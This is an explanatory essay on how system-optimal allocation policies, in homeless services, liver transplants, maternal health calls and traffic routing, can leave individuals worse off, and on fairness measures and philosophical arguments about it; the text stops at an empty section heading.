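# How allocation policies that are best for the whole can harm individuals, and what can be done about it

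## What a system-optimal allocation policy is and how a person can lose by it

An allocation policy is a rule for deciding who receives which scarce resource, and when. Transplant services use one to allocate donor organs, city agencies use one to fill housing places, and airlines use one to sell seats. Under some policies, a caseworker decides, guided by a points score. Under others, a computer predicts how each person would fare with each resource, then searches for the assignment with the best expected total outcome. Economists and computer scientists have mostly judged policies by that total. But a policy can have the best possible total and still leave some people worse off than they would have been otherwise.

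### Four policies and what they maximise

Los Angeles has far more people without homes than housing for them. Case managers there use assessment scores to decide which kind of help suits each person, as *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) describes. An American household may get transitional housing (up to two years' accommodation with intensive support), rapid rehousing (help with rent, without that support) or a bed in an emergency shelter. In *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, Kube, Das and Fowler (2023) estimated the probability that each household would ask for help again within two years if given each service. A computer then assigns each household one service, without exceeding any service's capacity, to minimize the expected number of returns to homelessness, which is the sum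 of the probabilities for the assigned services.

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, began matching donor livers to adult patients nationally instead of by region under its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The aim was to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. It chose to rank patients by "transplant benefit", which is a patient's expected survival with the particular liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant.

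ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so health workers ring some of them in person. At one time the programme had about 200,000 mothers enrolled and staff for 1,000 live calls a week, according to *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025), so ringing everyone once would have taken nearly four years. From 2022 a system called SAHELI chose whom to ring. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mother scores 1 in any week in which she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. SAHELI is designed to maximise the long-run sum of these scores, with near weeks weighted more heavily than distant ones.

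Airline booking is a commercial example. To get the most revenue from a whole flight, an airline may hold its last seat for a traveller who might pay more tomorrow instead of selling it cheaply today. The traveller who asked today may then go without.

A policy's *objective* is the quantity its designers set out to maximise, such as households that stay housed, years of survival, weeks of listening or revenue. A *system-optimal policy* makes the total across everyone as large as the supply allows. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers that used algorithms to allocate resources to people and found that at least 60% optimised over everyone at once. The goals ranged from the best outcomes to the shortest average wait to the lowest cost. Only about a third of the papers gave any ethical consideration to the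 choice of goal, though that choice strongly affects who goes without.

Who gets a resource also depends on each person's *response*, the change the resource makes to that person's outcome (statisticians call it the treatment effect). In liver transplantation, the response is the transplant benefit, which is survival with the liver minus survival without it. Allocation also depends on the *arrival process*, the order and rate at which people needing the resource appear. Two patients with identical prospects can fare very differently if one of them joins the list in a week with no suitable liver.

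### Two households and one place

Suppose two households need a place and service A has only one free, so the other household goes to service B. Household 1 returns to homelessness with probability 0.2 if it goes to A and 0.3 if it goes to B. For household 2, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. The old policy gives the place in A to household 1, perhaps because it rang first. The expected number of returns to homelessness is then 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

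Moving the place to household 2 lowers expected returns to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, or two fewer returns for every ten such pairs. A planner who wants the fewest expected returns must make the move, even though it raises household 1's risk by half, from 0.2 to 0.3.

The move depends on how much place A lowers each household's risk, not on how well each would do there. A lowers household 2's risk by 0.3 and household 1's by only 0.1, so each exchange of this kind lowers total risk by 0.2. Household 1 would do better in A than household 2 would, but it loses the place because it can manage nearly as well without it. With thousands of households and several services, an improvement may take a chain of moves instead of a direct exchange, but the gains along the chain must still add up to more than the losses.

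The planner could also draw lots. Here are the two policies so far, together with two lotteries:

| Policy | Household 1's risk | Household 2's risk | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy: place goes to household 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weighted lottery: 70% chance for household 1 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Coin toss | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| System-optimal policy: place goes to household 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

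### Worse off than what?

Saying that household 1 has lost means comparing its result with another, called the *baseline*. The *individual loss* is the amount by which a person's result falls short of the baseline. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) requires a named reference policy because "harm is inherently relative", and *Counterfactual harm* (2022) includes a default action, policy or event in its definition.

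The Indian phone calls show that whether a person loses by a policy depends on what the policy is compared with. An early trial, reported by Verma and colleagues, divided 23,003 mothers among an algorithm of SAHELI's type, a round robin (calls in turn) and no live calls. A mother whom the algorithm passes over has lost nothing compared with no live calls, but she may have lost her turn compared with the round robin. On average a turn made little difference, since the round robin reduced the cumulative fall in listening by 5.2%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. But a turn may have mattered a great deal to a mother whom a call would have kept in the programme.

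Arguments about allocation tend to run together at least three baselines, and the two households show how they come apart.

The most familiar is the old policy. Against it, household 1 loses 0.1 when the place moves.

Another baseline is the result of a comparable person, so whether someone has lost depends on what makes two people comparable. If asking for help on the same day is enough, household 1 has not lost, since both households face a risk of 0.3 after the move. If comparable households must have the same prospects, a twin with household 1's exact probabilities might apply a week later, meet no competitor and get a place in A. The twin's risk would be 0.2 and household 1's 0.3, purely because of when each arrived. That gap would remain even if the old policy had also sent household 1 to B.

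There is also the equal share. Nobody can divide one place, so an equal share has to mean an equal chance. The coin toss gives household 1 a risk of 0.25, and against that baseline the system-optimal policy costs it 0.05. (A coin toss is equal only *ex ante*, before the draw. *Ex post*, after it, one household has the place and the other does not.)

The same household can be worse off by one of these baselines and better off by another. Under the weighted lottery, household 1's risk is 0.23, which is higher than under the old policy but lower than under an equal share. If the old policy stays in force, household 2 loses nothing relative to it, but its risk is three times household 1's and well above the 0.45 of a coin toss. A planner who forbids all losses relative to the old policy therefore preserves whatever was wrong with it.

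The coin toss is not neutral either, because which household it seems to favour depends on the measure used. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, distinguish "improvement", which is how far people end up above the result of their worst option, from "regret", which is how far they end up below the result of their best. Under the coin toss, household 2 ends up 0.15 above its worst option on average and household 1 only 0.05 above, so the toss seems to favour household 2. But household 2 also ends up 0.15 below its best option and household 1 only 0.05 below, so by regret the toss seems to favour household 1. Mashiat and colleagues proved that no policy can equalise both measures between two groups unless the average gap between best and worst option is the same in each. When they examined real records of homeless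 services, the allocation favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

Harm could also require more than falling below a baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) requires both that the person is worse off than under the alternative and that the result lies below some default level of wellbeing. Household 1's chance of staying housed drops from 0.8 to 0.7. This loss counts as harm if the default is 0.75 but not if it is 0.65, so somebody has to defend the choice of default.

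### A loss is not yet an injustice

A person may clearly lose without being wronged. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who succeed in competitive examinations or overcrowded professions benefit from others' disappointment, but that society gives the disappointed no right to be spared it unless the winners used fraud, treachery or force. His argument applies only partly to allocation policies. He defends open competition because it serves the general interest, which is itself an appeal to the total. In addition, household 1 goes without because an official chose a rule with that result, not because it lost a contest, so it can fairly ask for the reason.

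There are respectable reasons for choosing one person over another, but they conflict. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster's study of how institutions ration things and picks out principles that depend on individual welfare. An institution may serve those in greatest need, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who will gain most. If B is the fallback for whoever misses out on A, household 2 has the greater need (0.6 against 0.3) and the greater gain (0.3 against 0.1), while household 1 would have the better outcome in A (0.2 against 0.3). Household 1 therefore has a complaint only if housing should go to those who will be best off afterwards, a principle that suits elite schools better. Das does not think that any of these principles is right everywhere. Organ programmes often put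 the sickest first even where transplanting healthier patients earlier might give better results overall, partly because people find it damaging to live in a society that might abandon them.

### Why somebody usually loses

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if somebody gains and nobody loses. Moving the place to household 2 is not one, because household 1 loses. If household 1 had been better suited to B, with a risk of, say, 0.15 there, the same exchange would have helped both. Old policies do contain mismatches like this, as well as slack, such as the seat that would otherwise fly empty. A planner who maximises a total will make all of these improvements, but will also make every exchange in which the winner gains more than the loser loses, because that raises the total too. When every place is full and nearly everybody wants the better service, most of the remaining exchanges are of this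 kind. Kube and colleagues found their optimised assignment "not Pareto-improving", with 21% of households predicted to do worse than under the original one.

This differs from *Pareto efficiency*, which means that no further Pareto improvement is possible. The system-optimal policy is always Pareto efficient, but in the example the old policy is too, because nobody can help household 2 without hurting household 1. Pareto efficiency is therefore no basis for choosing between them. Economists also use a weaker test, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is acceptable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to compensate anyone, however, and household 2 has no obvious way to hand over part of its lower risk of homelessness. A planner who wants to protect household 1 can instead limit how much worse off anyone may become, though this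 usually makes the total outcome worse.

### Groups and individuals

Most checks on allocation policies look for differences in average results between groups, such as men and women. Mashiat and colleagues use group averages because any allocation under scarcity must go against some individuals, so standards that protect each person are too strong to meet. But a policy can pass every group test and still impose large losses on individuals.

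Suppose two neighbourhoods each contain one household of each kind, and the same move is made in both. The average risk in each neighbourhood falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so there is no gap between them before or after, but one household's risk in each has risen by half. Conversely, if a charity pays for extra places that only families with children may use, the gap between families and single people widens, although nobody is worse off than under the old policy.

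Scauda and colleagues discuss a starker case, which Mueller and Pearl devised in 2023. A treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among women, it saves 28% and kills no one. Among men, it saves 49% but kills 21% who would have lived without it, which gives the same net reduction of 28 points. A comparison of the group averages therefore shows no difference between women and men. No one can observe the same man both treated and untreated, so the trial alone cannot establish the 21%. Mueller and Pearl needed a second, non-experimental dataset to obtain it, and with real data such a figure can rarely be determined exactly.

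## What a total leaves out, shown on a road network

A planner who wants the best total maximises u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where uᵢ is person i's utility. That sum doesn't change if two people exchange results (a swap), or if one person loses a unit and another gains one (a transfer). For the two households, risks of 0.2 and 0.6 add up to 0.8 expected returns to homelessness, as do 0.6 and 0.2 (a swap) and 0.4 and 0.4 (a transfer). Better predictions or a faster computer may help the planner find a lower total, but neither is a reason to choose one allocation over another with the same total.

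Transfers are easier to deal with than swaps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) lists two common alternatives to the sum: egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities. Suppose utility is a household's chance of staying housed. Moving two households from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 each leaves the sum at 1.2 but raises egalitarian welfare from 0.4 to 0.6 and Nash welfare from 0.32 to 0.36. Swapping 0.8 and 0.4 changes none of the three, because none depends on which household was better off before. Anyone who cares about losses against a baseline has to include that baseline in the objective or in a constraint.

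### Two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou devised a road network simple enough to show all this with a little algebra. Many drivers want to get from one town to another, and each can take one of two roads. The long road takes c hours regardless of traffic. The short road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it.

When c = 1, the short road never takes more than an hour, so drivers who each choose their own fastest route all use it, and all of them take an hour. This is a *user equilibrium*, in which no driver can save time by switching. Morandi (2021) recounts in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* that John Wardrop distinguished it in 1952 from the *system optimum*, in which total travel time is as low as possible.

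The optimum depends on how much one more driver adds to total travel time. On the short road, that driver travels for x hours and delays the drivers already there by x hours in all, adding 2x hours. On the long road, the driver adds only c hours. A planner should therefore move drivers to the long road until 2x = c, or x = c/2. With c = 1, half the drivers take each road. Those on the short road now take half an hour and those on the long road still take an hour, so the average falls to 0.75 hours and nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium.

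If the long road instead takes 1.2 hours, the equilibrium is the same as before, with everyone on the short road for an hour. The optimum puts 60% of drivers on the short road, which then takes 0.6 hours, and 40% on the long road. The average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.84 hours, but the drivers on the long road travel 20% longer than they would if everyone chose their route selfishly.

As the long road gets slower, the planner sends fewer drivers there, but each of them loses more. At c = 1.9, the optimum sends only 5% of drivers that way and lengthens their journey from 1 hour to 1.9 hours. The other 95% save 0.05 hours each. Averaged over all drivers, the gain is 0.0475 hours and the loss is 0.045, so the average journey is 0.0025 hours, or nine seconds, shorter. A planner who minimises the total must make the change even for this small improvement.

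System-optimal routing doesn't always make some drivers worse off. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which a new link makes selfish drivers slower. In *On the properties of path additions for traffic routing*, Bettini and Prorok (2022) calculate that every selfish driver takes 92 units of time after the link opens, while the system optimum leaves the link unused and every driver takes 83. The routing that is best for the total is also better for every driver, and the only obstacle is that drivers who see the new link will use it. On Pigou's roads, with c above 1, the routing that is best for the total conflicts with some drivers' interests.

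### Measuring unfairness between drivers

Traffic researchers usually describe unfairness as a ratio of travel times among people making the same trip. *Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares three such ratios. *Loaded unfairness* divides the time on the slowest route in use by the time on the fastest one in use. *User equilibrium unfairness* divides the time on the slowest route in use by the time the same trip would take at the user equilibrium. *Average unfairness* divides the average time by the time on the fastest route in use. Su and colleagues introduced this last ratio because they wanted a measure that a single unlucky driver could not dominate.

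Here is what the three give at the system optimum on Pigou's roads, where the equilibrium time is always 1 hour:

| Long road takes | Drivers sent there | Short road takes | Average time | Loaded unfairness | Average unfairness | Equilibrium unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.9 |

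Loaded unfairness is 2 in every row, although no driver is worse off than at equilibrium in the top row and some drivers' travel times nearly double in the bottom one. Average unfairness falls as the individual losses grow, because fewer people suffer them. Only equilibrium unfairness tracks these losses, because it compares a driver's time with the time for the same trip under selfish routing, while the other two measures compare a driver with a luckier driver. Su and colleagues prove that average and equilibrium unfairness have no general relationship. In one of their examples, which takes the bottom row to its limit, average unfairness approaches 1 (perfect fairness) while equilibrium unfairness approaches its maximum.

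That maximum depends on how sharply travel time rises with traffic. At a system optimum, every route in use has the same marginal cost, which is a driver's own travel time plus the delay that driver causes others. If travel time is proportional to traffic, the delay equals the driver's own time, so marginal cost is at most twice travel time and no route in use can take more than twice as long as another. If travel time rises with the nth power of traffic, the limit is n + 1. Su and colleagues showed that average unfairness has this same worst case, which earlier researchers had established for the other two. Engineers commonly use a formula with a fourth power, which puts the theoretical limit at 5. The ratio is lower on real networks. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which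 some drivers took nearly twice as long as others on the same trip.

Two identical pairs of Pigou roads, one after the other, show that plans with the same total travel time can treat drivers differently. With c = 1, the optimum puts half the traffic on each road of each pair. A planner could give half the drivers the short road both times (1 hour in all) and the other half the long road both times (2 hours), or give every driver one short road and one long one (1.5 hours). Both plans put the same traffic on every road, so the total travel time is the same. Su and colleagues point out that loaded unfairness is 2 under the first plan and 1 under the second. A planner who looks only at total travel time has no reason to choose the second plan, even though it is fairer.

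### Limiting the unfairness

Where fairness does increase total travel time, a planner can minimise that total subject to a cap on unfairness. Researchers call the solution a *constrained system optimum*. On Pigou's roads with c = 1.2, a cap of 1.2 on loaded unfairness rules out the long road. The ratio stays within the cap only if the short road takes at least an hour, which happens only when everyone is on it. The cap therefore brings back the selfish equilibrium, with no reduction in total travel time.

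The same cap on *average* unfairness is far looser. It lets the planner send up to 29% of drivers down the long road, which lowers the average travel time to about 0.852 hours, close to the unconstrained 0.84. Su and colleagues prove that, on networks of parallel roads like this one, capping average unfairness always gives a lower total than capping loaded unfairness at the same level, unless the loaded cap doesn't raise the total. In their simulations of four real networks, including Anaheim and Sioux Falls, the same held at every level they tried, apart from one data point. But an equal cap on average unfairness always permits more, because average unfairness is never higher than loaded unfairness. In this example, the lower total requires 29% of drivers to spend 1.2 hours on the long road, 20% longer than at the equilibrium.

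Caps like these are hard to compute with. Suppose again that c = 1.2 and the cap on loaded unfairness is 1.2. Sending everyone down the short road is acceptable, and so is sending everyone down the long road, because in each case all drivers take the same time. Mixing the two solutions half and half gives travel times of 1.2 and 0.5, a ratio of 2.4, which breaks the cap. Most fast optimisation methods work only if every mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. According to Morandi, even a simplified version of the problem, which limits the length of each driver's route, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case. Early researchers avoided part of the difficulty by fixing a list of eligible routes in advance, such as those not much longer than the shortest. But traffic then changes the travel times, so drivers on eligible routes can end up with much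 more unequal journeys than the planner intended.

Jalota and colleagues avoid the cap. Their *interpolated assignment* routes traffic as if each driver counted their own travel time plus a fraction α of the delay they cause to others. With α = 0 this gives the selfish equilibrium, and with α = 1 the system optimum. They solve the problem for many values of α and keep the solution with the lowest total travel time among those that are fair enough. On Pigou's roads with c = 1.2, setting α = 0.5 puts 80% of drivers on the short road. This lowers the average travel time to 0.88 hours, achieving three-quarters of the possible saving, and only half as many drivers take the long road as at the optimum. Jalota and colleagues also prove that if travel times are polynomials of degree m, unfairness cannot exceed β as long as α is no greater than (β − 1)/m.

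On six real networks, Jalota and colleagues found that the method could cut unfairness by half while adding at most 2% to total travel time. It took less than half a second per solution on a laptop, about 90 to 670 times faster than an established method. The added travel time may be larger on other networks, because selfish routing was already close to optimal on these six. They note that on some other real networks, selfish routing may take up to twice the optimal total time. The method is also provably optimal only for two-road networks. On other networks it finds good solutions, but a small change in α can make unfairness jump when a new route comes into use.

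Drivers won't necessarily follow any of these plans, since somebody on the long road could save time by switching. Tolls can remove that incentive. With α = 0.5, the right toll on the short road is worth 0.4 hours, so that 0.8 hours of driving plus the toll equals the 1.2 hours on the long road. Every driver then gives up the equivalent of 1.2 hours, which is worse than the equilibrium's 1 hour. But the toll raises the equivalent of 0.32 hours per driver, and if the road authority shares it equally, everyone ends up at 0.88. The winners then actually compensate the losers, which the Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't require. These figures hold only if everyone puts the same value on an hour.

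### Taking turns

Drivers can also compensate each other without money, by taking turns. With c = 1.2, 40% of drivers must take the long road each day, so over a five-day week each commuter could take it twice. Each would then travel for 2 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.2 hours, against 5 at the selfish equilibrium, so everybody gains. If the planner instead sends the same people down the long road every day, total travel time is the same, but those people spend 6 hours a week on the road and the rest spend 3.

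To choose between these two plans, a planner needs a record of who took which road yesterday, but the usual way of specifying an objective doesn't include one. In *reinforcement learning*, where a computer learns a policy by trial and error, the designer specifies a reward that depends on the present state, the action and the next state. Such a reward is *Markovian*, meaning that earlier history doesn't affect it. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness over time is usually not Markovian. For example, a planner with 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries could send 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then 20,000 a month to country B for two months, or send each country 10,000 a month for all four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first schedule the people of B wait two months while people in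 A are being vaccinated. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish long-term fairness, which a planner assesses once at the end, from periodic fairness (assessed every month, say) and anytime fairness (assessed at every step).

Suppose a telephone health programme promises every mother a call at least once every ten weeks, but its state records only who is listening this week. If everyone is listening now, the state is the same whether a particular mother was last called three weeks ago or twelve. A reward that depends only on the state must also be the same in both cases, so it cannot express the promise.

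The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. Here a counter for each mother is enough. It resets to zero when she gets a call, rises by one each week without a call, and stops at ten. The designer can then penalize any week in which a counter stands at ten. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a fix of this sort is possible exactly when the measure of how each person is doing takes only finitely many values and a machine with a fixed, finite memory can compute the value from the history. The number of weeks since the last call, capped at ten, meets these conditions, but the total number of calls ever received doesn't, because it can grow without limit over an unlimited period.

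Guaranteeing that no mother is skipped requires a constraint, because a penalty is added to the rest of the reward and can be outweighed. If skipping one mother increases listening among the others enough, the best policy will skip her and accept the penalty.

Memory also makes learning harder. With twenty mothers and eleven possible counter values for each, there are 11²⁰ combinations, or more than 600 billion billion. To learn more from each trial, Alamdari and colleagues had their program work out, after every real step, what would have happened if the memory had held something else. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers and one doughnut at a time, this method produced a fairer distribution than the other learning methods they tried. They tested it only on small simulations like that one.

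Kumar and Yeoh simulated allocation over longer periods. At each step, ten people competed for two items, and two of them always had a high need, so a policy that maximised each step's total would keep choosing those two. A program that tracked everyone's cumulative benefit learned to share fairly over periods of up to 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it did no better than a program with no memory, because the running totals had grown too large to learn from. Kumar and Yeoh's solution is to multiply the old total by a factor such as 0.99 at each step before adding the new benefit, so that older benefits count for less and the total can never exceed a fixed limit. Programs that used this method kept learning however long the period was.

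Kumar and Yeoh defend letting the past fade partly because people themselves give less weight to old grievances, and partly because perfect memory can seem unfair. If Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins, a policy that equalises lifetime totals gives Bob everything until he has caught up. Someone whom a service neglected for years might disagree. A fading total is also a poor way to keep a promise about waiting times. With a factor of 0.9 per week, a mother who had calls twelve and thirteen weeks ago has a remembered total of 0.54, while one who had a single call nine weeks ago has 0.39. The first appears better served, but she is the one to whom the programme has broken its promise. The counter correctly identifies her, and it stays small without fading.

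### The case for adding up

There is still a serious argument for judging policies by the total. If you were equally likely to be any of the commuters on Pigou's roads, with c = 1.2, you would be certain to take an hour under selfish routing. At the system optimum, you would have a 60% chance of taking 0.6 hours and a 40% chance of taking 1.2, an average of 0.84. If you cared only about your expected travel time, you would choose the optimum. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that an impartial person should judge any social arrangement this way. With an equal chance of being anyone, the best choice is the one with the highest average utility, which for a fixed number of people also has the highest total.

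Harsanyi had a second argument that doesn't rely on imagined ignorance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call it a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. Its first premise is that individual good and overall good obey *expected utility theory*, so the value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Its second premise is *ex ante Pareto*: if two gambles are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

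The argument compares two coin tosses. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In the first toss, heads gives each of them the fruit they want and tails gives each a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann a 50% chance of an apple and Bob a 50% chance of a strawberry, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good. If two coconuts are worth zero, the first toss is worth half the value of pleasing both, and the second is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Pleasing both is therefore worth the sum of pleasing Ann alone and pleasing Bob alone. When Bob's result is fixed, overall good rises and falls with Ann's good, and the same holds for Bob when Ann's result is fixed, so overall good is a sum of their utilities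 on suitable scales.

One way to resist the conclusion is to reject ex ante Pareto for gambles, even while accepting it for certain outcomes. The first toss always treats Ann and Bob alike, while the second always gives only one of them what they wanted, and people who think this inequality matters will say that the first toss is better. Another way is to reject expected utility theory for overall good. If giving a single housing place to either of two identical households is equally good, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than picking one. Many people think the toss is fairer, a point that the economist Peter Diamond pressed in 1967. Harsanyi replied that the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being either household, but this is unlikely to satisfy a household that asks why nobody tossed a coin this time.

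The theorem adds up utilities, which are numbers that describe how good gambles are for a person. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure well-being. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi against them in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Whoever is right, the theorem does not support adding up hours on the road, or any other convenient quantity, unless that quantity is proportional to utility.

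The best-known reply to the charge that totals favour the fortunate is that utility is usually *concave* in money and other goods, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to someone who already has plenty. A planner who maximises total utility will then give priority to the worse-off, even without any special concern for equality. But concavity rules out only the harshest trade-offs. Suppose the burden of a road journey grows with the square of the time it takes. With c = 1.9, the plan that saved nine seconds on average now raises the average burden from 1 to about 1.04, so the planner drops it. With c = 1.2, the average burden falls from 1 to 0.79, so the planner goes ahead, although 40% of drivers still lose.

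If a household either returns to homelessness or doesn't, its expected utility rises linearly with its probability of staying housed. Cutting one household's risk from 0.6 to 0.5 therefore adds as much to total expected utility as cutting another's from 0.2 to 0.1, assuming that homelessness is equally bad for both. To favour the household at greater risk, a planner has to replace Harsanyi's sum with a concave welfare function, which gives more weight to the same reduction in risk when the initial risk is higher.

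### Whose gain makes up for whose loss

John Rawls rejected utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A sensible person puts up with the dentist today to avoid worse pain later. Rawls argued that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, accepting a loss to one person for a larger gain to another. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner, 2023) explains that this objection is usually read as being about compensation. The dentist's patient is compensated for the pain by a later benefit. When the benefit goes to somebody else, the person who bears the loss, whose life "is the only life he has," as Robert Nozick put it, gets nothing in return.

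This objection closely fits the commuters. Someone who takes the long road on Monday and Tuesday and the short road for the rest of the week is like the dental patient, but someone who takes the long road every day so that others can get home sooner is not. Total travel time is the same in both cases, and Rawls objects that a utilitarian has no basic reason to care which happens.

Chappell and Meissner, who are sympathetic to utilitarianism, reply that the beneficiaries are separate people too, each with only one life. If nobody could ever be made to bear an uncompensated loss for others, the state could not tax the rich to help the poor, which Rawls himself supported. They also deny that a utilitarian must treat people as interchangeable. Someone with only enough antivenom for one of two victims can value each of them separately and feel torn, even if saving either would produce the same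 total. On this view, a loss is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it, even when imposing it was right.

They also defend adding up small benefits, using Derek Parfit's argument that refusing to do so can leave everyone worse off. In his example, a community of just over a million people chooses, once for each member, between giving that member an extra year of life and giving each of the million others an extra minute. Choosing the minutes every time gives everyone about two extra years, while choosing the year, which may seem obviously right in each case, gives everyone only one.

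In Parfit's community, however, everybody takes a turn as the person with the year at stake. Each person who loses a year also receives small gains that outweigh the loss, as commuters do when they rotate. Chappell and Meissner extend the argument to single choices. They argue that if each choice has the same value whether or not anyone makes the others, then choosing the minutes must be better even once. That holds if value is a total, but the person who loses the year still gets none of the minutes that others gain.

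The reply about taxation shows that people have no general right to veto losses, and a driver who occasionally had to take the long road could hardly claim one. But the objection is stronger when the losses keep falling on the same people, or when a loss is large and can't be made up later. Household 1 can't take the place in service A next week instead, and a patient who misses a liver may not live to see another. Harsanyi's impartial chooser would accept those risks in exchange for an equal chance of being the one who gains. Household 1 never had that chance, since the planner already knew its risks and gave the place to household 2 because of them.

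## When people respond differently to the same service

A planner first has to estimate each household's risk under every service, including the ones the household never uses. The planner then looks for the assignment with the lowest total risk, which moves places from people who respond less to people who respond more, as it did with the two households. Kube and colleagues did both steps with real records and counted how many households the reassignment would help and hurt.

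### Predicting each household's risk

The records covered 13,940 households that used homeless services in one American metropolitan area between 2007 and 2012. The area offered shelters, transitional housing, rapid rehousing and homelessness prevention, which gives short-term help to households about to lose their homes. Providers served eligible households in order of arrival. A household counted as re-entering the system if it asked for help again within two years of leaving, even if it got none. Nearly half of the households that re-entered had only called the hotline and had received no further service by the end of the two years.

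The raw re-entry rates are a poor guide to what each service does. The rate was 43% for households that went to shelters and 14% for those that received prevention, but most of the second group still had homes when they asked for help. To separate the effect of each service from differences between the households, Kube and colleagues used *Bayesian additive regression trees*, a method that adds together many small decision trees. They gave it the service each household received and 35 features of the household, such as income, age and earlier calls to the hotline. They then changed the service, kept everything else fixed, and predicted the probability of re-entry again. For the largest group of similar households, the average predicted risk was 21% with prevention and 32% in a shelter, a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 29 in the raw rates.

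### Assigning the places

For the households arriving in a given week, a computer then minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is household i's predicted risk in service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household goes there and 0 if it doesn't. Every household must get exactly one service, and no service may take more households than actually entered it that week. This is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Many such problems are very slow to solve, but this one is equivalent to a matching problem with a fast exact method, and each week took 0.03 seconds on average.

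Kube and colleagues ran the program on 10,043 households over 166 weeks. Of these households, 2,765 actually re-entered. The model predicted 2,855 re-entries under the original assignment and 2,611 under the optimised one. Kube and colleagues report a 5.57% reduction, which compares the predicted 2,611 with the actual 2,765. Comparing the two predictions gives 244 fewer re-entries, or 8.5%. This comparison is more consistent because the model slightly overestimated re-entries under the original assignment and may do the same under the optimised one.

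Under the new assignment, 4,388 households (43.69%) kept the same service. The model predicted that 3,522 (35.07%) would do better than under the original assignment and 2,133 (21.24%) would do worse. (The paper's discussion refers to one-third of households losing useful services, but its counts give about a fifth.) Risk fell by an average of 12 points for households that moved from a shelter to prevention and rose by an average of 3 points for those that moved the other way. About four-fifths of all moves were offset by moves in the opposite direction between the same two services. The rest were mainly from rapid rehousing into transitional housing, from transitional housing into prevention and, to make room, from prevention into shelters.

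### Who lost

The households that lost were mostly better off to begin with. Their average income was $2,009 a month, against $872 among the households that gained. They had also made fewer calls to the hotline and waited less time for a service. Among households that were already homeless when they entered the system, 80% gained and 10% lost, compared with 3% and 43% among those coming from homes they owned. The computer moved help towards people without homes because they responded more, although nobody had told it to favour need.

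It is less obvious that these losses were harms. If the predictions are right, all 2,133 households do worse than under the old policy. But that policy served people in order of arrival, which gives nobody a strong moral claim to a particular place. Many of the households that lost out probably still had a lower risk of re-entry than those that replaced them. If harm requires falling below some acceptable level, as well as doing worse than under the old policy, many of these households may not have been harmed.

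The losses may also be more serious than they appear from the averages. The losing households had more children, 1.41 on average against 0.50, so their incomes had to support more people. Dividing average income by average household size gives roughly $755 per person for the losers and $570 for the winners, a much narrower gap than in household income. A family that goes to a shelter instead of getting help to stay put has presumably lost its home, but the objective still counts this as a success if the family doesn't ask for help again within two years of leaving the shelter.

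### A limit of five points

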